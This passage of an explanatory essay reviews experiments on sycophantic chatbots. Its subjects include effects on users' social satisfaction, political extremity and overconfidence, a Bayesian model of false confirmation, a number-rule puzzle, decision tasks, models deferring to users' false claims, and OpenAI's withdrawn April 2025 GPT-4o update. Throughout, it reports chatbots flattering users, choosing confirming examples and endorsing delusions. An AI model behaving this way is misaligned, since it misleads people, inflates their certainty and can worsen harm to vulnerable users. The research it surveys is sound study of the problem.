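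At the end of the study, users of the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral one, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a random user of the neutral chatbot would be more satisfied than a random user of the sycophantic one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family.

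Many harms one might expect didn't appear. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, and the researchers found no significant difference in mood, intellectual humility or certainty about their own views. Satisfaction seems to have dropped because people's standards changed. People felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, and that narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the drop.

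The sycophantic chatbot also had benefits. Its users felt better after their conversations, found them more helpful and felt more understood than users of the neutral chatbot did. In a separate study of 391 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot gave users more emotional support and more certainty about what to do next, with no significant loss of practical information. When 500 people tried all three styles, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them best and found it easiest to talk to.

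For someone going through a divorce alone, feeling understood for an hour may be valuable in itself. Bentham would count the pleasure as a good. But the paper contrasts this feeling with support from other people, which research has linked to greater humility and closer relationships. The sycophantic chatbot produced neither effect over the three weeks.

### More certainty, but about what?

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Rathje, Ye and colleagues asked whether agreeable chatbots also affect political beliefs. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the three experiments, which involved 3,285 people in total. In the first, 1,083 people discussed gun control with GPT-4o, which was told to validate their views, told to challenge them, or given no special instructions. A control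 group talked to it about dogs and cats. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and healthcare. The third separated validation from facts, with some chatbots only agreeing or disagreeing and others also giving information.

People became more extreme in their views and more certain of them after talking to the sycophantic chatbots, and less so after talking to the disagreeable ones. They saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. One-sided facts were mainly responsible for the effect on beliefs, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. These different effects fit the suggestion that agreement and praise are separate dispositions.

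A more extreme belief isn't always worse, because someone who becomes certain of a truth may have gained knowledge. But the participants included both Democrats and Republicans. If people on opposite sides of a factual question all became more certain, some of them must have moved away from the truth. The others moved toward it, but one-sided facts didn't give them much better grounds for their beliefs.

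However, Conlon and Schwardmann report that Rathje and colleagues found no effect from standard models without the special instructions. The results are therefore much stronger evidence about chatbots told to validate people's politics than about ordinary chatbots. Sycophantic chatbots in these experiments also made people rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy, but the three-week experiment found no such effect compared with a neutral chatbot.

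### A formal model of false confirmation

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, model mathematically how a chatbot could mislead even a perfectly rational user. The user has seen some data, *d*₀, and gives each hypothesis *h* a probability *p*(*h* | *d*₀). She picks one hypothesis, *h*\*, according to those probabilities and mentions it to the chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot then shows her data that would be likely if *h*\* were true, rather than new data from the real world, as an unbiased source would. She updates her beliefs by Bayes's rule as if the data had come from the world.

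Averaged over the hypotheses that users might mention and the data, *d*₁, that they might receive, the result is

*E*[*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁)] = *p*(*h* | *d*₀).

Users' average belief stays the same, but each user becomes increasingly convinced of whatever she happened to mention.

Suppose 100 people are trying to guess a rule about numbers. Each thinks there is a 60% chance that the rule is "goes up in twos" and a 40% chance that it is "even numbers", so 60 of them mention the first rule and 40 the second. After seeing enough examples tailored to the rule they mentioned, each person is almost certain of it. The group's average confidence in each rule hasn't changed, but if the rule is "even numbers", 60 people are now almost certain of something false.

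This result follows from the model's assumptions, so it isn't evidence that real users behave this way. The most important assumption is that users don't realise the chatbot is choosing examples to suit them. A user who knew this would learn nothing from the examples but wouldn't be misled by them.

### Looking for a hidden rule

Batista and Griffiths then tested 557 people on a similar problem. The participants saw the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three were even. Over three rounds, they guessed the rule, rated their confidence in the guess from 0 to 100, and got another set of numbers from GPT-5.1. All the sets were meant to satisfy the true rule, but the chatbot's instructions about which sets to show varied by condition.

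When the chatbot showed random sets of even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule. When it had no special instructions, only 5.9% did, but participants' confidence still rose by 5.4 points. When it was instructed to choose sets that fit the participant's guess, 8.4% found the rule and confidence rose by 9.5 points. So the chatbot without special instructions seems to have chosen examples much as it did when instructed to confirm guesses.

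The experiment gives less support to the claim that flattery was responsible. Among participants whose chatbot was told to validate people enthusiastically, but not which numbers to show, 11.8% found the rule, twice the rate with the ordinary model. The researchers had also predicted that fewer people would find the rule after seeing examples that fit their guess than after seeing examples that contradicted it, but the difference (8.4% versus 14.1%) wasn't statistically significant. They suggest that the ordinary model may have treated a guess as a request for supporting examples, which could mislead someone without any attempt to please.

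The experiment had no group working without a chatbot, and people working alone might have done no better than users of the ordinary model. The psychologist Peter Wason found with this puzzle in 1960 that people tend to look for examples that fit their guesses. The random examples also reduced confidence by 56.8 points on average, so the group that received them avoided false certainty partly by becoming very unsure.

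### A sycophantic chatbot that improved decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann compared decisions people made with and without a chatbot, and their results are the strongest evidence against the usual worries about sycophancy. They gave 1,510 people ten decisions each from a set of thirty, such as estimating a tax bill, investing some money, or deciding how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before making some of the decisions.

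The ordinary chatbot, which used either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, was clearly sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, and it was more agreeable than disagreeable in all thirty tasks. Even so, it moved people away from their first leanings, and the gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations. On tasks with a correct answer, people's errors fell by 0.12 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers who predicted the results, 82.3% expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

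This is probably because the chatbot gave people useful information along with the encouragement. Someone inclined to keep the whole $3 has probably already thought of the reasons for keeping it, so one reason for sharing may affect her more than three familiar reasons for keeping it. This may also explain why Batista and Griffiths found something so different. In their number puzzle, the chatbot could help only through its choice of examples, and the ordinary chatbot chose examples that fitted the person's guess.

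Sycophancy did affect the participants, though. For some of them, Conlon and Schwardmann told the chatbot to help them feel confident about the answer they were leaning toward, and the share of considerations supporting that answer rose to 77%. This more sycophantic chatbot no longer moved people away from their first leanings. It also reduced errors by less than the ordinary chatbot did, though the difference wasn't always significant, and it made people more certain of their answers.

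If adding sycophancy reduces the benefit, removing it would probably increase the benefit. The experiment had no candid chatbot, so it didn't test this. Still, on the most natural reading, the ordinary chatbot resembles the invented adviser who does clients more good than harm, but less good than a candid adviser would.

The tasks were also unlike many of the questions people bring to chatbots. Few people are proud of their first guess about a stranger's tax bill, but someone asking about their own plan to open a bakery may have spent a year on it. People may be much more willing to accept a correction when they have little invested in being right. This could also explain why Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, while people discussing their own lives in other experiments preferred sycophancy.

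### Deference that is sometimes useful

A chatbot should sometimes revise its answer when a user contradicts it about a fact. The user may know, for instance, that her town changed its parking rules last week. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that sycophancy about facts comes from this generally useful tendency to revise answers in light of new information. They still consider it a failure, because the model gives a user's unsupported claim more weight than it deserves.

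Researchers tested four recent models, Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, on multiple-choice questions. Each prompt included a claim that a wrong answer was right, and the researchers varied who made it. The models chose the wrong answer more often when the claim came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, but they chose it much more often when the claim came from an apparently reliable source, such as an expert or a textbook, than when it came from the user. It made little difference whether the user would see the answer or only an independent grader would. These results are some evidence against the idea that the models gave way to win the user's approval.

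Opus 5 changed its answer to the one the user suggested 21% of the time, and Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. In half of these questions, the model had started with a wrong answer and the suggestion was correct, so these are not error rates. When the same suggestions came from a reliable source, Opus 5 adopted 27% of them and Sonnet 5 adopted 98%. Opus 5 therefore looks much less sycophantic, but it is also much less willing to accept a good correction.

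Shapira and colleagues found a similar link inside two smaller models, from Meta and Alibaba. Among the billions of internal numbers in each model, they identified 1,000 that contributed to sycophancy and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic and kept nearly all their general abilities, but accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. When they searched separately for the numbers that contributed to accepting such corrections, they found about a third of the same 1,000.

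This affects how we should measure the harm that sycophancy does. Suppose a developer makes a model less sycophantic and it stops accepting 100 false claims from users, but also stops accepting 60 true corrections. We should count the 60 lost corrections against the gain, which is then smaller than a test of sycophancy alone would suggest. But the link between accepting false claims and accepting true corrections may be avoidable, and Shapira and colleagues call for training methods that would break it. They also found no consistent evidence that the same mechanism produces excessive praise or uncritical support in personal matters, so their argument doesn't defend the chatbots that told people they had no reason to apologise.

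### The GPT-4o update and rare harms

Experiments of this size can't tell us much about rare harms. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering, and withdrew it within days. The company later acknowledged in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* that its checks before the release had not been good enough. The episode shows that sycophancy can get worse in a widely used product, but the withdrawal shows only that OpenAI found the behaviour unacceptable. To find out how the update affected people, we would need to compare them with people who used the earlier version over the same days.

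The worst reported cases involve delusions, self-harm and suicide. *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on delusions associated with AI, describes research by Moore and colleagues that found conversations tended to continue when a chatbot endorsed a user's delusions. Endorsement may cause this correlation by keeping people talking, but people with strong delusions may also talk for longer and draw more endorsement.

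Even very rare harms could matter, because so many people use these products. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026. A serious harm that affected one user in 100,000 would probably not happen to any of the 1,510 participants in their study, but it would happen to 9,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users. If such harms are real and sycophancy causes them, they could outweigh many small benefits, but nobody yet knows how common they are.

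### Which comparison, and over how long?

The experiments seem to disagree partly because they compare sycophantic chatbots with different things.

| Experiment | Comparison | Length of use | Result for the sycophantic or ordinary chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | A critical chatbot | Eight turns | Users less willing to make amends |
| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* | A neutral chatbot | Three weeks | Users slightly less satisfied with their social lives, with no difference in mood or certainty |
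| Batista and Griffiths | Random examples | About five minutes | Far fewer discoveries |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | No chatbot | About three minutes | Smaller errors on tasks with a correct answer |

There is fairly good evidence that people learn less from a chatbot when it selects facts or examples to suit their opinions. There is no comparable evidence that people who use ordinary sycophantic chatbots end up knowing less than they would without a chatbot, and Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest the opposite. None of these experiments measured what participants still believed a month later.

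The evidence on welfare covers a longer period but is even less conclusive. People enjoy sycophantic conversations and say the conversations help them. After three weeks, the only clear harm to users was a small drop in satisfaction with other people. Sycophancy may also harm others, such as a friend who never gets an apology, but none of these experiments tracked the effects on them.

Some effects may take much longer than three weeks to appear. Researchers at Penn State found that models mirrored users' political views more when they could infer those views from the conversation, so chatbots may become more sycophantic as they collect more information about their users. Calacci, one of the researchers, said the benefits and risks of using such models long-term are still unknown.

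Experiments that last a few minutes also can't show what happens to people who act on bad advice. To find out whether flattery harms people who want to open a bakery, researchers could randomly give some of them a sycophantic chatbot, some a candid one and some no chatbot. A year or two later, the researchers would have to check how many people had opened one, how much money they had lost, and whether those who gave up were right to.
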